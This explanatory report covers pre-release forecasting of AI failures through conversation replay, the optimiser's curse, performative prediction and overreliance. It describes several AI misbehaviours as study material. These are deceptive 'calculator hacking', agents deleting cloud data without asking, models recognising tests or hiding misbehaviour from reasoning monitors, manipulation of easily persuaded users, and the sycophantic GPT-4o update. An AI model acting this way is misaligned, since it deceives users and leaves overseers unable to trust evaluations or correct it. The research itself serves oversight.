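Calculator hacking is a form of deception that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. Replay forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled to 35.2.

An error this large can't be due to chance. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate, but only three or four at the forecast rate. Either people wrote different things to GPT-5.4, or GPT-5.4 behaved differently in the test software than in ChatGPT.

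To separate these explanations, the researchers ran another replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages that people had written to GPT-5.4 itself. This splits the error into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] · [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left-hand factor changes only the conversations, keeping the model and test software the same, so it measures the effect of changes in what people wrote. The right-hand factor compares replayed replies with the real replies to GPT-5.4's own users, so it measures errors in the test environment. The two can cancel out. For example, if the change in conversations doubled the forecast and the test environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

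The test environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect environment. The environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. They suspect that the main cause was sampling software that differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed the difference.

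The assumption that people would keep writing the same things therefore held up fairly well, but the test was easy, because GPT-5.4 belonged to the same series as GPT-5.2, ran in the same app, and received the sampled messages at most three and a half months later. An error of 2.5 could still matter if a company had set a strict limit on some failure. Failure rates also varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they changed between releases, although OpenAI's adjustments to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

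### Finding new failures and avoiding obvious tests

According to Williams and colleagues, the automated search would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. This was the only important new failure they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of how well the search finds rarer problems. A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of failure. If the search catches everything that appears at least ten times, GPT-5.4 probably did not have a new failure more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

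Replay also makes it harder for the new model to recognise a test. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests. Many conventional tests look like exam questions, and better grading would not make them harder to recognise.

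### Replaying the work of AI agents

An AI agent's next step depends on files, websites and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

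The simulated tools were unconvincing until the researchers gave this language model more information: a record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The researchers showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with it. Random guessing would give 50%.

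OpenAI used this method before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI flagged 34 actions by Astra and 73 by Sol that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

The simulation was less convincing this time: the judge chose Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of other models. If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, the figure of 34 is too low. But the gap between the two models was about as large in tasks where neither had shown such awareness. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because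 outside customers give Codex different work.

### What replay leaves out

In each replay, the new model writes only one reply, and any earlier replies came from the old model. A replay therefore cannot show a new model drawing a lonely user into dependence over 50 messages. This limitation may have contributed to the low forecast for emotional reliance, though the test environment must explain part of that error. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. Simulating several turns also requires something to write the user's later messages, which would bring back the problems of simulated users.

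The ChatGPT forecasts also cover only some of OpenAI's users. The researchers left out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so failure rates in those chats could be quite different.

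Failures are harder to forecast when a model has new features, because people will use it in new ways. If a new model could make phone calls, few old conversations would contain a request for one, so replaying more old conversations would hardly help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that showed new kinds of failure during limited use inside the company. Existing pre-release tests had missed these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

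Very rare failures will usually escape as well. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the probability that a random sample of one million contains no example is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, it would take about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures a day. The researchers propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate, but this works only if somebody can tell in advance which conversations are risky. OpenAI continues to use adversarial tests for rare and severe failures.

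The grader relies on the new model's written reasoning to detect many kinds of dishonesty. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. If that trend continues, forecast rates of dishonesty could fall even if models become no more honest.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million ChatGPT conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly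 predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but far too imprecise to check whether a model meets a limit. An outside evaluator would usually have to grade without seeing the models' reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0 in the categories other than harmful content.

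The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those sampled contain at most two user messages, so they are a poor record of how people now use AI agents. In the six categories most closely related to agents' work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. However, replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, so old conversations can sometimes reveal a new failure.

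Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, and the two rankings put them in nearly the same order. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might have favoured OpenAI's models. The agreement also doesn't show that either ranking predicts failures in real use. Checking that requires each company's private conversations, so outside evaluators still can't measure the error in their forecasts without the companies' help.

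## Why predictions fail once designs are optimised and released

Each of OpenAI's replays tested one new model, but a company that can easily simulate its users will often test many designs and keep the one with the best predicted result. This selection makes the winning prediction less reliable, even if the behaviour model is just as accurate. Release creates a different problem, because people adapt to a new product and stop behaving like the people in the old data.

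### The best-looking of 100 designs

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than estimated, even when the errors in the estimates average zero. An option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its estimate was favourable, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

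Suppose a team simulates 100 versions of a warning screen. Their true values V(d) average 0 and have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1. The prediction errors e(d) also average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Both follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. The predicted values V̂(d) = V(d) + e(d) then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's predicted value is about

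2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5.

True values and errors vary equally, so on average each supplies half of this figure. The winning screen is truly worth about 1.8.

The simulation was still useful, because a screen chosen at random would be worth 0 on average. But if the team requires a value of 3 for release, it will usually approve a screen that falls well short. The same calculation shows that the problem grows with the number of designs.

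| Designs compared | Winner's predicted value | Winner's true value | True value of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The same problem can arise with a single design if a team releases it only when a test shows an improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a harmful change whose true effect is as large as the test's typical error. Suppose a revised warning lowers the share of users who respond correctly by 2 percentage points, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of tests will still show an improvement, by 1 point on average. In those cases, the team will release a harmful change with evidence that it helps.

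The curse also affects experiments with real users. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study it in *Valuing Winners*, which looks at A/B tests, where chance differences between groups of users have the same effect as prediction errors. Simulation makes the problem worse mainly because it lets a team compare thousands of designs, which no A/B test could do.

### Correcting the winner's prediction

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which combines each prediction with what the team knows about such designs in general. If m is the average value of the designs, s(V) the standard deviation of their true values and s(e) that of the errors, the corrected prediction is

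m + w · [V̂(d) − m], where w = s(V)² / [s(V)² + s(e)²].

The correction shrinks every prediction towards the average, and by more when the errors are larger. In the example, w is ½, so the winner's predicted 3.5 becomes about 1.8, which is right on average.

When all predictions are equally uncertain, correcting for that uncertainty changes the forecast but not the choice of design. When some are more uncertain than others, the correction can also change the choice. Suppose the true values of designs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A behaviour model predicts a value of 3 for an unusual design, with a standard error of 2, and a value of 2 for a familiar one, with a standard error of 0.5. The corrected values are 0.6 and 1.6, so the team should pick the familiar design.

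To make the correction, a team needs past comparisons with real people that show how large its errors are. If it gets that figure wrong, it will shrink the predictions too much or too little. In simulations of A/B tests, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected estimates did best when the true differences between options were large, while corrections helped most when they were small. Correcting can also make an estimate so noisy that a company can no longer tell whether the winner beats its current design.

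Shrinking also can't remove a bias that all the predictions share. Suppose the simulated users are so cooperative that every prediction is 1 too high. The predictions now average 1, and the winner's is about 4.5. Shrinking it halfway towards that average gives about 2.8, which is still 1 too high because the average is too. The team can't discover this without results from real people for at least some of the designs. The bias doesn't change which design wins, but it may lead the team to release that design when they shouldn't.

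### When more searching makes the design worse

In the table above, the predictions are too high, but the winner's true value keeps rising as the team compares more designs. This assumes that errors are unrelated to the designs, but a behaviour model usually has larger errors for designs unlike those in its data. *WingBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents search for aircraft wing designs, describes the same problem with a quick approximate model of a wing's performance. The model's errors are largest for wings far from those in its data, which is where the search goes. A design with a fault that the model cannot detect has an advantage, because the fault does not lower its score.

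Behaviour models have similar blind spots. If simulated users read every word on a screen, a screen that buries its most important instruction in a long text may score very well. Suppose, as an invented example, that one design in 1,000 exploits such a flaw, with a predicted value of 10 but a true value of −5, and that the other designs behave as in the earlier example. The chance that at least one design exploits the flaw is 10% with 100 designs and 63% with 1,000. As more designs are searched, the winner's average predicted value rises, but its average true value eventually falls. The true value averages about 1.0 with 10 designs, 1.3 with 50, 1.1 with 100 and −2.3 with 1,000.

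Experiments with reward models show this rise and fall. A reward model is an AI system that predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers use it to train language models. It is therefore a behaviour model, and training a language model on its scores is a search for answers that it rates highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained a second one, the proxy, on the gold model's preferences and then optimised answers against the proxy. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. If d measures how far this selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones (the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence), the gold score changed roughly as

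R(d) = d · (α − β·d),

where α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The proxy's own score goes on rising, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

More data about people's preferences allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the true gain cannot exceed

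σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, K the KL divergence that the developer allows, M the number of comparisons in the data, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and may do harm. If p is near 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. A formula of this shape closely fitted the results of their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people, so neither study measures how far one can safely optimise against human judgement.

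Checking a chosen design with the same model used to choose it will not reveal that the model overestimated its benefit. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that report gains from choosing decisions with data. All but two estimated those gains with a predictive model. To see how large a false gain could be, the study simulated assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, using data constructed so that no assignment could do better than a random one. Estimating the gains with a predictive model still gave a figure of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published work on refugees.

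A common safeguard is to split the data, choose the decisions with a model trained on one half, and evaluate them with a model trained on the other. This protects against random errors, which differ between the halves, but not against a simplification that both models make, because they will be wrong about the same people. Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluation without a predictive model where possible. For example, if past refugees were assigned to cities at random, researchers can check how many of those who happened to go where the new method would have sent them found work. The result is noisier because it relies on fewer cases. After hearing the criticism, one of the refugee research teams used this kind of evidence and found real gains, so the original method may have been useful even though its evaluation could not show it.

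### Products trained against simulated users

Developers now train AI agents and assistants on conversations with simulated users. This is a much more intensive search than comparing 100 designs, because training adjusts the product over many rounds towards whatever earns a higher score. If the simulated users have a quirk that raises the score, the product can learn to trigger it.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) tested this directly by training customer-service agents with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The customer was set to give very predictable replies to one agent and more varied replies to another. The agent with the predictable customer scored higher in training. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2, so developers who tested only with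 the training customer would have missed the fall. The agent trained with the varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other. The test used only language models as customers, and the fall might be larger or smaller with people.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they trained with, then tested them with people. The simplest simulated user was a language model told to play a person with a certain goal. Training with it raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In the test with people, participants worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the trained assistant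 to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Another copy of the assistant did better after training with a simulated user that was itself trained on messages from real people in WildChat. People preferred this assistant to the untrained one in 58.1% of choices, and to the one trained with the role-playing model in 57.3%. Using a larger language model for the role-play brought no clear improvement, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. This suggests that training the simulated user on data from real people matters more than using a more capable model for the role-play. The study involved 283 people and only writing tasks, so real messages might not help as much in other settings, such as customer service.

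Testing a product with a second simulated user is useful but not enough. When Suh and colleagues paired the role-play-trained assistant with the simulated user based on real messages, it still scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant. A company could have mistaken this for independent confirmation of an improvement that people did not notice. Language models gave the scores in simulation, so the error may have come from the judges as well as the simulated users. *MIMESIS* (2026), which tests trained agents with nine simulated users, warns that language models from different companies may share the same biases.

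Making the simulated users more difficult does not necessarily help either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) examines agents trained with simulated users who leave out information. In one set of tests, these agents did no better than others with users who said little. Their performance fell less when users became less forthcoming, but only because it had been worse with forthcoming users.

Optimisation can find weaknesses in real people too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that a language model trained on simulated users' approval can learn to manipulate the small minority whose approval is easy to win, while treating everyone else normally. An average over all users would barely show this. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was overly flattering, partly because it had been trained on users' approval. None of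 these products had to detect that it was being tested, but an AI system that models its evaluators could exploit them more deliberately.

### How people adapt to a new design

Even a behaviour model that nobody has exploited can fail after a design is released, because the new design gives people reasons to change their habits. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and his argument is now known as the Lucas critique. Economists at the time predicted the effects of new policies with equations fitted to past behaviour. Lucas argued that those equations describe decisions people made under the old policy, and that people will decide differently once they understand the new one.

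One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. An earlier study had estimated its effect by assuming that companies regard every tax change as permanent. But governments often use such credits briefly to stimulate a weak economy, and a company that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy equipment sooner. Lucas calculated that a credit that is usually absent for five years and then available for one could have about 4.5 times the predicted effect on investment, though he expected a somewhat smaller figure in a model with realistic delays. The prediction in this case was too low, so adaptation doesn't always make a policy or product less effective than predicted.

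Lucas accepted that the equations made good short-term forecasts, but he denied that this was evidence about the effects of new policies, because a forecast under an unchanged policy doesn't test how people respond to a change. Likewise, a behaviour model that perfectly matches last year's users has learned P(y | old design), but the release decision depends on P(y | new design).

An invented example shows how this can reverse a design decision. Suppose operators in a control room answer a share

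a(n) = 0.9 − 0.02n

of alarms when there are n alarms per shift, because frequent alarms teach them that most are unimportant. The present system raises 5 alarms per shift, and operators answer 80% of them. Engineers fit a behaviour model to these records, and it predicts 80% for any design. A more sensitive system would raise 20 alarms per shift. The model predicts that operators will answer 16 of them, but they answer only 50%, or 10.

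Suppose that the present system detects 70% of dangerous faults and the sensitive one 95%, and that operators can't tell which alarms are serious. The behaviour model predicts that operators will respond to 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of faults with the present system and 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% with the new one. The true figure for the new system is 0.95 × 0.50, or about 48%. The engineers would replace the present system with a more dangerous one, and they could not have discovered the error by collecting more records from the old control room.

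Lucas thought that people's responses to a new policy are predictable only when they and the forecaster understand the policy in a similar way, so he favoured clear rules announced in advance. For the control room, this would mean explaining the new alarms to operators before measuring how they respond. If operators don't yet know during a trial that most alarms are minor, the trial would predict their behaviour in the first few shifts better than in the following year.

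### Retraining on behaviour that the product has changed

Engineers can update the behaviour model with data collected after release, but the updated model leads to new decisions, which change behaviour again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this process stabilises. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

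Let θ stand for a predictive model and D(θ) for the pattern of behaviour that results when people live with decisions based on it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, its average error after people have reacted is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

An *optimal* prediction is the θ that minimises PR(θ). A *stable* prediction, θ\*, has the smallest average error on cases from D(θ\*), the behaviour it produces, so retraining on that behaviour gives the same model again.

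Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal forecasts can differ. In a simplified version, a forecast of 0.5 + θ changes the true chance of heads to 0.7 + 0.1θ. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches the chance of heads it produces. The optimal forecast, which minimises average squared error, is 75%, although heads then comes up only 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating makes the coin slightly more predictable, which reduces the average error by more than the exaggeration adds. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable prediction can be far from optimal.

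Whether retraining reaches a stable prediction depends on how strongly people react. Perdomo and colleagues write ε for the most that behaviour can shift per unit of change in the model. They also require the error function to be well behaved: its slope must change at a rate of at least γ as the model moves away from its best setting, and its slope must never change faster than β times the change in the model or the data. If

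ε < γ/β,

repeated retraining converges to a single stable prediction, and each round reduces the remaining distance by at least a factor of εβ/γ. With a factor of ½, ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth. If people react more strongly than this, retraining may never settle. Imagine a navigation app that predicts which of two roads will be clear and sends all drivers there. The road fills up, the app switches to the other one, and after each update it is wrong again.

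The control room example shows both outcomes. Suppose the engineers want operators to answer eight alarms per shift, so they set the number of alarms by dividing eight by the predicted share that operators will answer. They start with 80% and raise 10 alarms, but operators answer 70%. They use 70% for the next update and raise 11.4 alarms on average, of which operators answer 67%. The process settles at about 12 alarms, of which operators answer 66%. If the engineers want 11 answers instead, no number of alarms will be enough, because operators never answer more than about 10 per shift. Each update adds alarms and lowers the share answered, and by the ninth update there are 54 alarms per shift and operators ignore all of them.

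An accurate prediction does not guarantee a good design. If engineers aim for eight answered alarms per shift, raising 33 alarms with 24% answered is also stable, but it leaves 25 alarms unanswered instead of four. A forecast that operators will answer almost no alarms would be even more accurate, because engineers would then raise so many that operators ignored them all. Engineers who retrain a behaviour model therefore have to check the outcome they care about, V(d), as well as the prediction error.

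### When these effects are small

The optimiser's curse is mild when a team compares a few clearly different options. Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) gives figures for three options whose estimates have a standard error of 1. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the overstatement is 0.54 (corrected from 0.22 in the original paper). If they are 3 apart, it is only 0.07, and the team picks the best option 98% of the time. More accurate predictions also reduce the overstatement. If the errors in the example with 100 screens were half as large, the winner's predicted value would be about 2.8 and its true value 2.2.

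Testing the winning screen again with new people removes the overstatement from the final estimate. The luck that helped the screen win does not carry over, so the new result will average 1.8. This works only if the retest plays no part in choosing the winner. If the team retests ten finalists and reports the best result, it will overstate the winner's value again, though by less, because luck will again affect which screen comes first. Real users are a much safer choice for the retest than another language model, which may share the behaviour model's bias.

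Adaptation matters less when people's habits are stable or the new design gives them little reason to change. If behaviour does not depend on the model at all, the stable and optimal predictions are the same, and ordinary forecasting works. OpenAI's replays came fairly close to this, since ChatGPT stayed much the same over the few months involved. Lucas expected most adaptation to be slow. Slow adaptation makes early results after release a better guide to the next few weeks, but it also means that a control room can look safe for some time before operators learn to ignore its alarms.

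## Overreliance by engineers and organisations

A team can know all these weaknesses and still rely too heavily on a simulation. *Overreliance* means giving a prediction more weight in a decision than its tested accuracy supports. The correction for the optimiser's curse gives each prediction a weight w, which depends on how large the behaviour model's errors have been. A team that acts on an untested model's predictions without correcting them has in effect set w to 1.

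### How a prediction gains weight

A language model's answer reads like testimony from a real person. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 qualitative researchers, most of them academics, and had each one recreate an interview from their own work with GPT-4 playing the participant. The researchers were sceptical at first, but GPT-4's answers included many of the same points their human participants had made, such as older people's lack of say over daily routines in care homes, and several researchers were impressed by the detail.

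The researchers' doubts returned after they asked more questions. One researcher had GPT-4 play a low-income Latina student admitted to an elite university, and then a student with no stated background. The Latina student's answers focused on what her community lacked, while the other student described ample resources and strong family support. The researcher could recognise the stereotypes because she had real interviews to compare them with. A product team that replaces interviews with simulated users has no such comparison. The team can also keep rewording a persona until the answers match its expectations, a risk that several of the researchers raised.

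People can find simulated answers useful without fully believing them. For *UXAgent* (2025), five user experience researchers examined the sessions of 60 simulated shoppers and called the data "not like real humans" but "very helpful". But researchers who practised interviewing simulated participants for *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) struggled to tell unfamiliar insights from the model's errors. Both studies report opinions and experiences, not measurements of overreliance.

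A precise number can also mislead, because people repeat it without the conditions attached to it. In the study of personal care products, "90% of human test-retest reliability" described how well the simulation ranked products, but someone reading it on a slide could easily mistake it for 90% accuracy in predicting sales. Researchers sometimes claim too much as well. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked whether the simulated people varied as much as real ones, and most of those that checked found too little variation.

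Simulation is so much faster than a trial with real users that a simulated result may be the only evidence ready when a release is due. That result may have been good enough for its original purpose but not for the release decision. Suppose a team uses simulated users to narrow 20 warning screens to three, and notes that 96% of the simulated users understood the best screen. An error that shifted every screen's score equally would not affect this choice. Six months later, release reviewers ask for evidence that at least 95% of users will understand the warning, and somebody gives them the 96% figure. The same error could now lead the company to release an unsafe product.

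### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also rely too heavily on data from real people. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the mistake to too much attention to short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

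OpenAI trains such updates partly on several reward signals, which score the model's replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes, such as those to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Engineers made many candidates and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests with some of ChatGPT's users, who preferred a version that staff called HH. Four employees said users were also more likely to return to HH daily. Results from offline tests, which don't involve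 live users, generally looked good too. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

Experienced staff also talk to each new model before release, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a test result.

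OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full withdrawal, which took about 24 hours and restored a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also too sycophantic.

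The signals came from real users, so the error was not in a simulation. In the formula for a design's value, V(d), the A/B test measured people's behaviour, P, directly. The mistake was in u, the measure of how good each result is. OpenAI treated a reply that users liked as good for them, but people can like flattery that harms them. Even a perfect simulation of those users would have supported the same release decision. Choosing the best-liked of several candidates made the problem worse, because it favoured whichever version flattered people most effectively.

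OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. But the commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff about competition and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

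OpenAI does not say how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is unclear how much weight their unease deserved at the time. A company could find out by recording its testers' concerns before every release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Researchers can measure overreliance directly in an experiment because they know when the advice is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

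In the largest experiment, with 420 students, GPT-4.5 was either right about all the first four questions or wrong about all of them. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. The fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and GPT-4.5 always argued for the wrong answer. Other students saw only a one-line message naming an answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

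| Advice on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | One-line message, with feedback | One-line message, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, students trusted the assistant about equally whether it had always been wrong or always been right (the difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance). Conversation also made the advice much more persuasive. Across all conditions, 42% of students accepted the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message. This is better evidence than the interviews that fluent language can lead people to give a claim more weight than it deserves.

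Feedback protected students from the bad adviser but made them more likely to accept the good one's mistakes. When they could see that GPT-4.5 had been right four times, two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. A company could make the same error if it sees a behaviour model predict several routine results correctly and then trusts it about something quite different.

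In an earlier experiment without feedback, about 90% of students accepted GPT-4.5's answer to a last question they were unsure about, whatever the assistant's record. They did so even though they rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one. In another experiment, people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

These participants were not engineers choosing a design, and GPT-4.5 was trying to persuade them, which simulated users normally don't do. Engineers may be more careful in their own field. But they tend to get slow and incomplete feedback, because they see how people respond to a design only after release and may never learn how people would have responded to the designs they rejected. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) suggests that designers may over-rely on AI, but its experiments tested simulated clicks, not designers' decisions.

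### More output than people can review

Human review is a common safeguard against bad AI output, but it weakens when the output grows faster than the reviewers' time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company whose chief technology officer told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

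The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of changes, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra load mainly by approving more changes without comment.

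The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the company may have dropped reviews that added little. But He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also describes AI-assisted changes outpacing reviewers, and quotes one company's instruction to its AI agents that people must not review the code.

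The study by He and colleagues is about code, not predictions of human behaviour, but simulated studies could put reviewers under the same pressure. If a team goes from two user studies a month to 200 simulated ones, nobody will have time to check the assumptions in each. Faulty predictions may also be harder to notice than faulty code, because they don't cause crashes.

### Matching the checks to the use

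Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, propose grading each use of a language model by its autonomy and its impact. Autonomy has four levels. At level 0 the model only improves an engineer's own input; at level 1 it makes suggestions that the engineer must approve; at level 2 it carries out tasks under supervision; and at level 3 its output is used unchecked. Impact is low, medium or high, depending on how much harm an error could do.

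Together, the two grades place each use at one of four levels of risk:

- Minimal risk requires only ordinary quality management and a person who checks that the output is plausible.
- Low risk calls for continuous monitoring and some explanation of the output.
- Medium risk requires validation before use and a person who confirms the results.
- High risk requires comprehensive validation, a fallback in case the model fails, and a structured safety process.

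For example, a tool that suggests better wording for requirements has autonomy level 1 and medium impact, which makes it low risk. A system that decides whether a law applies, for users who can't check the answer, is high risk.

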